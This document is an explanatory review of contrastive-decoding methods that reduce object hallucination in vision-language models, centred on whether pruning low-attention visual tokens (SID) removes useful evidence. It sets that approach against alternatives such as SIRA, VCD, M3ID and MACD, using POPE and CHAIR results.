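# Attention-based pruning of visual tokens as an internal counterfactual, and whether it removes useful evidence

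## Visual tokens, attention scores and contrastive decoding

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Such models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. Some methods aim to reduce hallucination without changing the model's weights. They run the model twice for every word it produces, once normally and once with part of its visual information missing. Words that still score well in the second run are probably based more on language patterns than on the picture, so these methods subtract the second run's scores from the first run's. Attention-based pruning of visual tokens is one way to remove visual information inside the model, without altering the image.

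### How a language model reads an image

*ID-Selection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder, typically a pretrained network such as CLIP, divides the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. The projector maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the text, usually after the system prompt and before the user's question. Unlike a text token, a visual token does not stand for an entry in a fixed vocabulary. It also corresponds only loosely to its patch, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches.

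The number of visual tokens varies widely with the model and the image resolution. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA, an open model family used for many of the tests in this literature, turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 tokens and one of 672 by 672 into 2,304. InstructBLIP, also open, compresses the whole image into 32, while Qwen2.5-VL handles as many as 16,384. Discarding nine tenths of the visual tokens therefore leaves about 58 in LLaVA at the lower resolution and about three in InstructBLIP.

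### The importance score

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, and in each layer every position in the sequence gathers information from the positions before it. It does so by attention. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. It multiplies the query of one position with the keys of the others, scales the products, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The position then takes in the average of the value vectors under those weights. In matrix form the weights are

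$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right),$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors and *M* is a mask that blocks attention to later positions. Each layer repeats the computation in several parallel "heads", each with its own learned projections.

The importance score takes a single row of this matrix, the one for the last position, from which the model is about to predict the next word. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, average that row over the *H* heads of a chosen early layer:

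$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(h)}_{\mathrm{last},\,i}$$

The score of visual token *i* is the average share of attention that the current text position gives it. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same average.

The score depends on the question and on the text produced so far, so it can change with every new word. When the image comes before the question, the mask stops the visual tokens from attending to the question, which then enters the score only through the query of the last position. The score also comes from a single layer. *Multi-Image Visual Token Pruning in Large Visual Language Models* (2026) reports that attention to the image concentrates at different depths in different models, and that methods built on LLaVA's shallow layers transfer poorly. Some models do not provide a usable score. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) gives no full results for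 Qwen3.5 under Self-Introspective Decoding because the layer the method uses has linear attention, which never computes these weights. It also gives no full results for MiniCPM-V2.6 on a food-recognition test, because 857 images yielded only 64 visual tokens each and the method had to select 100.

Papers define the attention score slightly differently. Chen and colleagues describe it as the average attention a token receives from all other tokens, while Huang and colleagues use only the attention it receives from the last instruction token. Other methods rank tokens by attention inside the image encoder, which has no access to the question.

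### Two opposite ways to prune

The term "attention-based pruning" covers both keep-high pruning, which discards the visual tokens with low importance scores, and keep-low pruning, which discards those with high scores. A reader who applies an argument about one to the other can therefore reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

Keep-high pruning acts on the pass that produces the answer. Its main purpose is to save computation, as in FastV, the method of Chen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues kept 16 of 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and retained 91.8 percent of its original performance, though their selection also penalises tokens that resemble ones already chosen. Pruning is also meant to remove distraction. *STAR* (2025) treats low-attention tokens as a source of misleading information in the deeper layers, and recommends pruning at intermediate layers so that useful visual information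 can spread first.

In keep-low pruning, the pass that produces the answer, called the full branch, uses the intact image and all visual tokens. Only a second pass, the reference branch, is pruned, and its scores are used only for subtraction. Huo and colleagues introduced this use of pruning and state that they preserve the least important tokens, contrary to ordinary pruning. In *CONCOR* (2026), the reference branch keeps the 100 lowest-scored of 576 tokens for LLaVA and 3 of 32 for InstructBLIP.

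Suppose a question is about a small cup in the corner of a photograph, but the cup's tokens get low attention scores. Keep-high pruning drops those tokens, so the later layers can't use them. Keep-low pruning retains them in the reference branch, so both branches have them. If both branches then support "cup" equally, the subtraction doesn't boost the word, while words that depend on high-scored tokens gain. The objection that pruning discards needed evidence therefore applies to keep-high pruning, while the objection to keep-low pruning is that the reference branch keeps too much.

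Pruning does not erase all of a token's influence in either case, because text positions have already absorbed information from every visual token in the layers before the cut, and that information remains.

### The contrastive rule and its filter

Contrastive decoding began with text-only models, as a comparison between a strong model and a weak one. In vision-language work the same model usually plays both parts. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, gave the rule that most later methods share. Write *z*(*w*) for the logit of a candidate word *w*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Then

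$$z_{\mathrm{cd}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\mathrm{full}}(w) - \alpha\,z_{\mathrm{ref}}(w).$$

The rule adds α times the difference (the normal score minus the reference score) to the normal score. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary decoding, and α = 1 is a common choice. Some papers use log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same result after the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

In an invented example, the full branch scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, and the reference branch scores them at 2.2 and 1.0. With α = 1, the new scores are 1.8 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", so the answer flips. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, track this through the margin, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". It is 0.5 in the full branch and 1.2 in the reference branch, so the new margin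 is 0.5 + (0.5 − 1.2) = −0.2. The calculation includes no check of whether the object is there, so the method works only to the extent that the reference branch favors "yes" more strongly when "yes" is wrong.

Subtraction alone can produce nonsense. The reference branch still follows grammar and common sense, so the rule also penalises perfectly good words, as Leng and colleagues point out. And a word to which the reference branch gives almost no probability can rise to the top although the full branch finds it implausible too, a risk that Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes for contrastive decoders generally. Most methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which admits a word only if

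$$p_{\mathrm{full}}(w) \ge \beta \max_{v}\, p_{\mathrm{full}}(v).$$

A word remains a candidate only if the full branch gives it at least β times the probability of the most likely word. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1. On a yes/no question, "no" is therefore excluded when "yes" is more than ten times as probable, a logit margin of about 2.3. The subtraction can then overturn an answer only if the full branch did not strongly favor it.

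Many experiments use sampling, which draws the next word at random according to its probability, instead of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. Under sampling, the filter removes unlikely words even at α = 0, so a comparison between contrastive decoding and plain sampling tests the filter and the subtraction together. Not all experiments apply the filter. On the food test, *Lost in Contrast* ran Gemma-3 with a contrast strength of 0.5 over the full vocabulary, and the other six supported models with a strength of 1 and the filter on.

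Methods that share the rule differ mainly in how they build the reference branch. Input corruption changes the image or video before the model receives it, for example with noise or masks. An internal counterfactual, of which keep-low pruning is the main example, changes the model's computation and leaves the input intact. A related method keeps the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt.

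### Measuring hallucination

Anand and colleagues define hallucination as output that is fully or partly inconsistent with the visual input. This includes wrong colours, counts and positions, but most of the tests concern object hallucination, the mention of an object that is absent. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that adds a fork to a plate of broccoli. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while one that predicted words from the preceding words alone proposed "fork". Contrastive decoding should remove this kind of error, which follows the language rather than the image.

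*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, the standard yes/no test. It has six questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", for each of 500 images, with half the objects present and half absent. Its three versions differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version uses randomly drawn objects, the popular version uses objects that are frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often occur with the objects in the picture. A common extended form covers three image datasets and has 27,000 questions.

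Several numbers summarise the answers:

- Precision is the share of "yes" answers for which the object is present.
- Recall is the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes".
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- The yes-rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with "yes".

Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP's recall barely changed between the random and adversarial versions (93.9 and 93.3 percent), while its precision fell from 85.1 to 67.7 percent and its yes-rate rose from 55 to 69 percent. Another early model, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular version. Its accuracy was 50 percent but its F1 was 66.7, so F1 can be misleading by itself.

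A model's yes-rate has to be compared with the true share of present objects, which is 50 percent on POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds an additional test from another dataset, with one present object and three absent ones per image, so a perfect model would answer "yes" 25 percent of the time. When a model answers "yes" too often, lowering the score of "yes" by the same amount on every question can raise accuracy without improving the model's use of the image, because the answers that flip are the least certain ones and may be mostly wrong.

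CHAIR, introduced by Rohrbach and colleagues, is the usual measure for free descriptions. It uses a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to 80 object types, then checks those objects against human annotations of the image. The instance version is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and the sentence version is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. Lower is better for both. If the picture has no bench, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" mentions three objects, one of which is absent, so it scores 0.33 on the instance version and 1 on the sentence version.

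CHAIR is sensitive to how much a model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions grew by about 40 percent and its sentence-level CHAIR score rose from 32.7 to 62.7. Researchers now usually ask for a detailed description and allow up to 512 tokens, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026). Even then, CHAIR does not penalise omissions, so a vague caption can score very well. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions.

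### The question in dispute

A reference branch is useful if it has lost the evidence for the right answer and little else. Huang notes that deliberately weakening a branch may remove ordinary language ability along with the unwanted bias. The dispute is whether discarding visual tokens by attention removes the evidence selectively enough, or whether it mishandles cues that the answer needs and shifts the output toward "no" or generic text.

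Huo and colleagues argue that pruning inside the decoder is better than disturbing the whole input, because the importance score adapts the reference branch to the question and the text so far, while disturbing the input adds its own noise. Xiao and Zhou (2026), in *MACD*, instead mask the input video at the objects and frames that are critical to the question according to the model's own gradients. Bendre and colleagues tested image noise, misleading instructions and keep-low pruning. They conclude that the subtracted difference has almost no relation to whether the model is hallucinating, and that the reported gains come from changes in how the model picks words.

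## The case for pruning inside the decoder

Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) needs a reference branch that gives high scores to objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, and low scores to the objects that are actually present. If the picture shows a plate of broccoli but no fork, subtracting such a branch lowers the score for "fork" and keeps "broccoli" as a candidate. Huo and colleagues argue that a model makes these mistakes when pruning after its first few layers removes the visual tokens it attends to most and keeps a few of those it attends to least.

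### Why the least-attended tokens

The objection to image noise and misleading instructions is that they disturb the input in the same way whatever the question. The disturbance may fail to bring out the tempting wrong object, and it shifts the scores of other words in ways unrelated to the picture. On the part of POPE that uses COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding answers 88.8 percent of the random questions correctly. Subtracting the scores produced with a noised image lowers this to 87.8 percent, and subtracting those produced with a misleading instruction lowers it to 87.9. On the adversarial questions, the two methods raise accuracy by 1.6 and 0.9 points respectively. The absent objects in the random version are easy to reject, so a loss there suggests that the subtraction is spoiling answers the model already had right.

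The same test gives a clearer result with sampling. On the adversarial questions, noise subtraction raises accuracy from 78.7 to 80.9 percent with the plausibility constraint but lowers it to 76.2 without the constraint. SID reaches 82.6 with the constraint and 82.2 without it, so little of its gain comes from the constraint. Reduced randomness cannot fully explain the gain either, because greedy decoding, which has no randomness, reaches only 79.3.

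The argument for pruning inside the decoder is that the text positions have already absorbed a rough description of the scene before the cut. After the cut, the reference branch has direct access only to patches that matter little to the question. These are mostly background patches when the question is about a cup in the foreground, and mostly foreground patches when it is about a couch at the back of the room. The later layers then have the type of scene but not the evidence for the object, so they fill in what such scenes usually contain.

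Huo (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World*, prints captions that LLaVA-1.5 generated from the pruned branch alone, with 50 of the 576 visual tokens. The normal model describes one photograph as a white dog in front of a television. The pruned branch describes a large yellow room with a couch, a remote control, a clock and a book, but no dog. For a second photograph, of a man flying a kite on a beach, the pruned branch mentions bushes, scattered people and a boat, but no kite. When noise is added to the beach photograph, the caption still mentions the kite. With a misleading instruction, the output is mostly an apology.

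Subtracting the pruned branch would therefore penalize "boat" but not "kite". Two hand-picked captions illustrate this mechanism but don't establish it. They also come from a branch that continues its own text, whereas SID's reference branch always continues the text selected using the combined scores.

### The algorithm

For every new token of the answer, SID goes through these steps:

1. Run the text and all visual tokens through the first layers of the language model. The cut comes at layer 3 in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Shikra, another open model, and at layer 5 in InstructBLIP.
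2. Compute the importance score of each visual token at that layer, from the current text position.
3. Keep the 10 percent of visual tokens with the lowest scores and drop the rest. This leaves about 58 tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 26 of 256 in Shikra.
4. Run the remaining layers on the kept tokens and the whole text. The result is the reference branch's score for each candidate word.
5. Run the full branch with all its visual tokens, subtract the reference scores with α = 1, apply the plausibility constraint and choose the next token.
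6. Add that token to the text and begin again with new importance scores.

Pruning leaves the text intact. Bendre and colleagues describe the result as a branch with weak visual evidence and preserved textual context. *CONCOR* follows the same loop and repeats the selection as the model generates the answer.

In an invented example of this loop, an image has six visual tokens, and the reference branch keeps the two with the lowest scores. The caption so far reads "A plate of broccoli next to a", and the image shows a carrot there and no fork. When the caption later reaches "on a", the scores have changed.

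| Visual token | Score after "next to a" | Score after "on a" |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Carrot | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Rim of the plate | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Table | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Window | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Wall | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The scores in each column add up to 0.29 because the remaining attention goes to the text. At the first step, the reference branch keeps the window and the wall. Suppose the full branch scores "fork" at 2.6 and "carrot" at 2.4, so greedy decoding would write "fork". The reference branch no longer has the carrot's token but still has the words about a plate of broccoli, and it scores "fork" at 2.5 and "carrot" at 1.2. With α = 1, the final scores are 2 × 2.6 − 2.5 = 2.7 for "fork" and 2 × 2.4 − 1.2 = 3.6 for "carrot", so the caption continues with "carrot". At the later step, attention has moved to the table, and the broccoli and the carrot have the lowest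 scores, so the reference branch keeps them and drops the table.

### Where to cut and how much to keep

Huo and colleagues varied the layer at which visual tokens are pruned and the share that is kept. Dropping every visual token after layer 1 gave a worse reference than keeping a few. They argue that, without visual input, the later layers produce "aimless" errors that have little to do with the picture. Such a reference corrects little, because it penalises words that the full branch would not have produced anyway.

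Pruning late in the decoder makes the method almost the same as ordinary decoding. By then the text positions have absorbed most of the image information they use, so both branches give nearly the same scores. If both give the same score *z*, the combined score (1 + α)*z* − α*z* equals *z*.

They also tried selecting tokens inside the image encoder, ranking them by the attention they receive from the vector that the encoder uses to summarise the whole image. This did not reliably help, they argue, because such a ranking cannot take account of the question or the text so far.

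The share of tokens kept seems to matter much less. On LLaVA-1.5, keeping 40 percent of them gave 83.1 percent accuracy on adversarial POPE, and keeping 10 percent gave 83.2 percent. A reference branch with 230 of the 576 tokens should contain much more of the evidence than one with 58, so the result fits the theory only if the evidence for an object is mostly in the highest-scoring tokens, which both settings remove.

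### What the method gains

With greedy decoding, SID improved the results of all four models that Huo and colleagues tested. The POPE figures are averages over three image datasets.

| Model | Adversarial POPE accuracy, greedy | With SID | Sentence-level CHAIR, greedy | With SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.6 | 78.5 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Shikra | 76.7 | 78.7 | 47.1 | 44.8 |
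| LLaVA-NeXT | 80.1 | 84.1 | 42.9 | 38.1 |

The gains are largest where the theory predicts. On LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rises by 4.1 points on the adversarial questions, which ask about objects that tend to occur with those in the picture, by 2.4 on the popular ones and by 0.7 on the random ones. General ability does not seem to suffer. Scores on two broad tests of visual understanding rose slightly, from 1,511 to 1,520 on MME and from 64.4 to 65.0 on MMBench, while subtracting a noised image lowered both. The model still makes mistakes about fine details such as eye color or vehicle type, which Huo and colleagues suspect come from the image encoder.

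The F1 score on the adversarial questions rose from 80.9 to 82.2, much less than accuracy did. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, F1 is higher than accuracy when a model answers "yes" more than half the time, and lower when it answers "yes" less than half the time. LLaVA-1.5's F1 went from above its accuracy to below it, so part of the gain came with a shift toward answering "no".

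The most informative experiment compares selection rules. It keeps the cut at layer 3 and the number of surviving tokens fixed, and changes only which tokens survive in the reference branch. The results are for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO alone, so the baseline differs slightly from the one above.

| Tokens kept in the reference branch | Random POPE | Adversarial POPE | Sentence-level CHAIR | Instance-level CHAIR |
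|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference branch (greedy) | 88.8 | 79.3 | 49.6 | 14.4 |
| Lowest scores (SID) | 89.3 | 83.3 | 44.2 | 12.2 |
| Random choice | 88.4 | 80.9 | 48.6 | 13.5 |
| Highest scores | 87.0 | 76.5 | 57.9 | 25.6 |

Keeping the high-scored tokens does real harm. This is expected if they hold the evidence, because the reference branch then supports the right word and the subtraction penalises it. Keeping randomly chosen tokens helps a little on the adversarial questions and hurts a little on the random questions, much like image noise. So the score carries useful information, and the benefit of SID depends on which tokens the weakened branch keeps.

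But the table doesn't show why the low-scored tokens work best. A random tenth of the image usually includes some patches of the object in question. The low-scored tenth may do better because it contains fewer of them, whether or not the surviving patches evoke anything. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SID with a branch that has no visual tokens from layer 3 onward, but the empty branch that Huo and colleagues discuss was cut after layer 1.

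A simpler use of the same scores is to take a weighted average of the full branch and a branch with the high-scored tokens, instead of subtracting a branch with the low-scored ones. This reached 89.1 percent on the random questions, almost level with SID's 89.3, but only 80.1 percent on the adversarial questions, against 83.3 for SID and 79.1 for greedy decoding in the same comparison. Strengthening the evidence mostly reinforces what the model already predicted and does little to correct a wrong object that the scene suggests.

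### Why the contrast fades in long captions

Most of this evidence concerns yes/no questions, which need a single word of answer. Captions run to hundreds of tokens, and there Anand and colleagues found a limit. They measured how much the image still matters at each point of a caption by comparing two predictions for the next token: *P*, from the normal model, and *Q*, from the same model without any visual tokens. The measure is

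$$\mathrm{VD}(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\lVert \sqrt{P_t} - \sqrt{Q_t}\right\rVert_2,$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no candidate word in common. It falls steeply as the caption grows. The text written so far already states much of what the picture shows, and a model can continue from "a woman standing in a grassy field next to a white horse" without looking at the picture again.

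This is a problem for any reference branch that lacks only visual tokens. If removing all of them barely changes the prediction, subtracting one branch from the other has almost no effect. Anand and colleagues derive this for a branch with no visual tokens and extend it to SID, which removes fewer. Yet hallucinations become more frequent toward the end of a response. In one of their examples, SID describes a snowy lake and mountains fairly accurately but adds a nonexistent horse in the last sentence.

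Their method, CRoPS, keeps the SID branch and adds a second reference branch that has no visual tokens and also lacks the text tokens with the highest attention scores. The combined rule is

$$\log p = (1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\log p_{\mathrm{full}} - \alpha_1 \log p_{\mathrm{low}} - \alpha_2 \log p_{\mathrm{text}},$$

up to normalization. Here *p*<sub>low</sub> comes from the SID branch and *p*<sub>text</sub> from the branch with most of its text removed. The second branch starts with 10 text tokens, drawn from the prompt and the caption so far, and the number rises slowly, to about 22 after 512 tokens. The weight α₁ stays at 1. The weight α₂ starts at zero and grows as *e*<sup>0.02*t*</sup> − 1, which passes 1 after about 35 tokens and 6 after about 100. At such weights the subtraction could promote almost any word, so late in a caption the method depends heavily on the plausibility constraint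 to limit the candidates.

On LLaVA-1.5, CRoPS lowered the sentence-level CHAIR score to 39.5, from 57.0 for plain sampling and 48.9 for SID. Recall of the objects in the picture was 76.3 percent, against 75.0 for plain sampling, so the improvement did not come from leaving out more of them. The reduced-text branch scored 43.2 when used alone, so adding the SID branch lowered the score by almost four points. Replacing the reduced-text branch with one that lacks only the image raised the combined score to 45.1, which supports the view that the late errors come through the text.

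The same experiments address the question the selection test left open by comparing SID with M3ID, an earlier method that removes every visual token before the first layer and subtracts more strongly as the caption grows. On LLaVA-1.5, M3ID had a slightly lower CHAIR score than SID (47.1 against 48.9) but also lower recall (74.8 against 77.9 percent), and the two methods scored almost the same on POPE. Keeping the low-scored tokens therefore has no clear overall advantage over keeping none, though the two methods also differ in contrast strength. One result suggests the specific effect that Huo and colleagues describe. In captions of pictures with a dining table, SID reduced false mentions of things that often appear with one, such as people, cups and bottles, more than M3ID did.

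SID's gains were smaller in Anand and colleagues' runs than in the original ones. With sampling, accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions rose from 76.4 to 77.9 percent, whereas Huo and colleagues reported a rise from 78.7 to 82.6. Anand and colleagues pruned at layer 2, kept 25 percent of the visual tokens and excluded the least likely words from the baseline's sampling as well. Any of these choices could explain the difference. On the newer LLaVA-NeXT, SID left the sentence-level CHAIR score almost unchanged (37.4 and 37.0) but raised the instance-level score from 8.9 to 10.7. Recall also rose.

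### Branching halfway through the network

Other methods keep the internal reference but change internal layers or attention paths instead of selecting visual tokens. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) lists several. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with SIRA in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* SIRA's two branches share a single computation through roughly the first half of the network. In the last 16 layers of LLaVA-1.5, or the last 14 of Qwen2.5-VL, the reference branch cannot attend to any image position. SIRA needs no importance score, uses α = 0.5 and always takes the highest-scoring word, without a plausibility constraint.

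The argument for the shared half is that both branches start from the same interpretation of the prompt and the picture, so any difference between their predictions must come from the later layers' access to the image. Qin and colleagues checked this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, by measuring how far the reference's next-token prediction departs from the normal one. The divergence was 0.012 for SIRA, 0.172 for an image with shuffled patches and 0.231 for a blurred image. A small divergence means few side effects, but it would be just as small for a reference that changed nothing, so the measure has to be read together with the accuracy results.

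SIRA's accuracy peaked in both models when the branching point was in the middle of the network. SID cuts earlier, at layer 3, when the text positions hold only a rough description of the scene, but it leaves some visual tokens in place, so the reference branch still keeps information about the scene. SIRA removes all the visual tokens, so it has to wait until the text positions have absorbed more. Both groups found that removing all the visual tokens near the input works poorly and that cutting near the output has no effect.

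In their comparison, SIRA beat SID throughout. On LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions was 79.0 percent for the base model, 81.4 for SID and 84.1 for SIRA. Sentence-level CHAIR for long captions was 50.6, 46.2 and 43.6, in the same order. On AMBER, another captioning test, which also measures how much of the picture a description covers, SIRA cut the share of responses with hallucinations from 33.7 to 21.6 percent and raised coverage from 50.7 to 53.7. SID cut the share to 27.5 percent, but coverage fell slightly to 50.2. SIRA answered "yes" more often than the base model on every part of POPE, by 2.2 to 9.8 points, so its higher accuracy did not come from answering "no" more often. SIRA takes about one and a half times as long as ordinary decoding.

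SIRA's margin over SID is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because Qin and colleagues decoded SIRA greedily but ran each competing method in its original decoding configuration. Their base score for LLaVA-1.5 on the random COCO questions is 83.3 percent, close to the 84.9 that Huo and colleagues report for sampling and well below the 88.8 they report for greedy decoding. SIRA scores 89.3 on those questions, the same as SID with greedy decoding in the original SID paper. On the adversarial questions, SIRA scores 84.1 and greedy SID scores 83.3.

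The gap between SID and SIRA is wider on Qwen2.5-VL, the newer of the two models. SID raised the base model's accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions only from 83.4 to 83.8 percent, and lowered it from 85.1 to 84.9 on the random questions from another dataset, GQA. SIRA reached 87.8 and 92.2 on the same two sets. The idea of an internal reference seems to transfer to this model better than SID's specific combination of an early cut and a tenth of the tokens.

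## The case for masking the input instead

SID uses attention scores to find the evidence and removes it partway through the decoder. By then the text positions have absorbed some of that evidence. The scores may also point to the wrong tokens. A method that changes the image or video itself avoids both problems, because no layer receives the hidden part, but it also needs a way to choose what to hide. The early methods degrade or remove the whole picture. Xiao and Zhou's method, MACD, tries to hide only what the question depends on.

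### Noise and missing images

Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), the method of Leng and colleagues, makes its reference image by adding random noise in many small steps, a procedure borrowed from image generators called diffusion models. Each step shrinks the previous image slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

$$v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon_t.$$

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the original image, γ sets the amount of noise per step, and ε<sub>*t*</sub> is fresh noise of the same average strength for every pixel value. After *T* steps the result is

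$$v_T = (1-\gamma)^{T/2}\,v_0 + \sqrt{1-(1-\gamma)^T}\;\epsilon,$$

where ε is pure noise. The first term, which carries the picture, fades as *T* grows.

Leng and colleagues give γ as 0.1 and use 999 steps for POPE and 500 for their other tests. With a constant γ of 0.1, the original image would keep about 7 percent of its strength after 50 steps and practically none after 200, so the model would receive nothing but noise. Yet in Huo's beach example, the caption of the noised photograph still mentioned the kite. The software probably adds noise more slowly than the stated setting implies, so anyone reproducing the method needs the actual schedule.

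Noise is used because a model with an unclear picture falls back on what is usual. Leng and colleagues show that as noise is added to a photograph of a black banana, "black" becomes less probable as the banana's color and the model favors "yellow" and "green". Noised images also lead the model to hallucinate more of the objects that are common in COCO or often appear with a dining table. SID's reference branch is meant to produce the same kind of error. Too much noise seems to remove the benefit. On four MME subtasks that test for hallucination, the total score was 592 with 500 noise steps and 558 with 999, compared with 565 for ordinary sampling.

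M3ID leaves the image out altogether. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, use the same model with only the text as the reference branch. They assume that the normal prediction is a mixture of two others, one that makes full use of the image and one that has no image, and that the share of the first shrinks exponentially as the text grows. Solving for the first gives the rule

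$$\log p = \log p_{\mathrm{full}} + \left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right)\left(\log p_{\mathrm{full}} - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

up to normalization, where *t* counts the generated tokens and λ sets how fast the image loses influence. The contrast strength therefore starts near zero and rises exponentially, like the second weight in CRoPS.

Some words are obvious with or without a picture, such as "butter" after "peanut", and subtraction could penalize them needlessly. M3ID therefore switches the correction off whenever the full branch gives its top word a probability above a set threshold. The plausibility constraint in VCD and SID only limits the candidates, so subtraction can still reorder those that remain. Favero and colleagues report that M3ID reduced hallucinated objects in captions by 25 percent and improved accuracy on POPE by 21 percent for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

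*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) adds two more ways to build the reference. One shrinks the image by a factor of 32 on each side and enlarges it again, which removes the detail. The other uses an image-editing model to insert the object that the question asks about. If the object is absent from the original, the edited image contains false evidence for it, so the reference branch favors "yes" and subtracting that branch makes "yes" less likely. If the object is already there, the edit should change little. Editing helped InstructBLIP more than the other references did, but it helped LLaVA-1.5 only slightly on POPE. No reference was best for every model and test.

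Except for the edited image, these references do not depend on the question. Leng and colleagues suggest blurring individual objects as a likely improvement and note that they have not covered video. MACD addresses both points.

### How MACD chooses what to hide

A good reference, in the view of Xiao and Zhou, lacks the evidence that the model needs for this particular question and keeps the rest of the video. The method has six steps:

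1. An object detector, YOLOv11, finds the objects in each frame. The software links the detections across frames and turns each object into a soft mask, a map of values between 0 and 1 with smooth edges. It keeps small and partly hidden objects because they often cause hallucinations.
2. Each object's mask receives a strength *r*, which starts at 0.75. Where masks overlap, the strongest one applies. A further mask covers whole frames.
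3. The model receives the masked video and predicts the words of the question, one after another. The loss is the average of −log *p*(*q*<sub>*n*</sub> | masked video, earlier words) over the question's words *q*<sub>*n*</sub>, so it is high when the question is hard to predict.
4. Gradient ascent changes the strengths in the direction that increases this loss:

$$r \leftarrow r + \eta\,\nabla_r \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p\left(q_n \mid V_{\mathrm{masked}}(r),\, q_{<n}\right).$$

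5. The software rounds the strengths to three levels. A strength above 0.75 becomes 1, one below 0.75 becomes 0, and one that is exactly 0.75 stays there.
6. The masked video goes into the reference branch, and the usual contrastive rule and plausibility constraint choose each word of the answer.

The main experiments use a single gradient step, after which a strength is above 0.75 whenever its gradient is positive, however small. Rounding therefore keeps only the gradient's sign, and an object that matters slightly gets the same full mask as one that matters greatly. The rounding is still essential, since accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 0.71 with the three levels and 0.62 with the unrounded strengths, the same as with ordinary decoding.

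The loss also measures how well the model predicts the question, not the answer. This makes sense when the object is present, because hiding a dog makes the word "dog" harder to predict. When the object is absent, the method may hide the wrong thing. If the question asks about a fork and the video shows a plate but no fork, the plate makes "fork" easier to predict, so gradient ascent may mask the plate. The reference branch would then lose the cue that leads the model to answer "yes", and the subtraction would do little to correct the error.

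One of Xiao and Zhou's own tests suggests that this is not a general failure. They wrote POPE-style questions about objects for a set of videos and asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer them. MACD reduced the rate of false "yes" answers about absent objects from 40 to 17 percent, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Accuracy rose from 0.72 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.79) to 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91). The test didn't include SID.

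### What the targeting contributes

The ablation study removes or replaces parts of MACD. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B and EventHallusion, a test of whether video models report events that did not happen.

| Reference branch | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Full MACD | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Fixed mask strengths | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| No frame mask | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| No frame mask, fewer frames | 0.74 | 0.64 |
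| Learned noise over the whole video | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Learned noise on objects | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Learned noise on frames | 0.73 | 0.66 |

MACD is no better than ordinary decoding if either the learned strengths or the frame mask is removed. Fixed masks also reduce recall by 11 points, so a poorly targeted input mask can make a model miss true events. Xiao and Zhou attribute the same harm to pruning inside the decoder.

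They also asked people to rate a MACD mask and a random mask of equal area for each of 50 videos. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how well each mask hid the relevant evidence while leaving the rest visible. MACD's masks averaged 3.10 and the random ones 2.40, and 38 percent of MACD's masks scored at least 4, against 10 percent of the random ones. The targeting is therefore better than chance but often poor. The comparison also doesn't cover SID, which selects tokens by attention score rather than at random.

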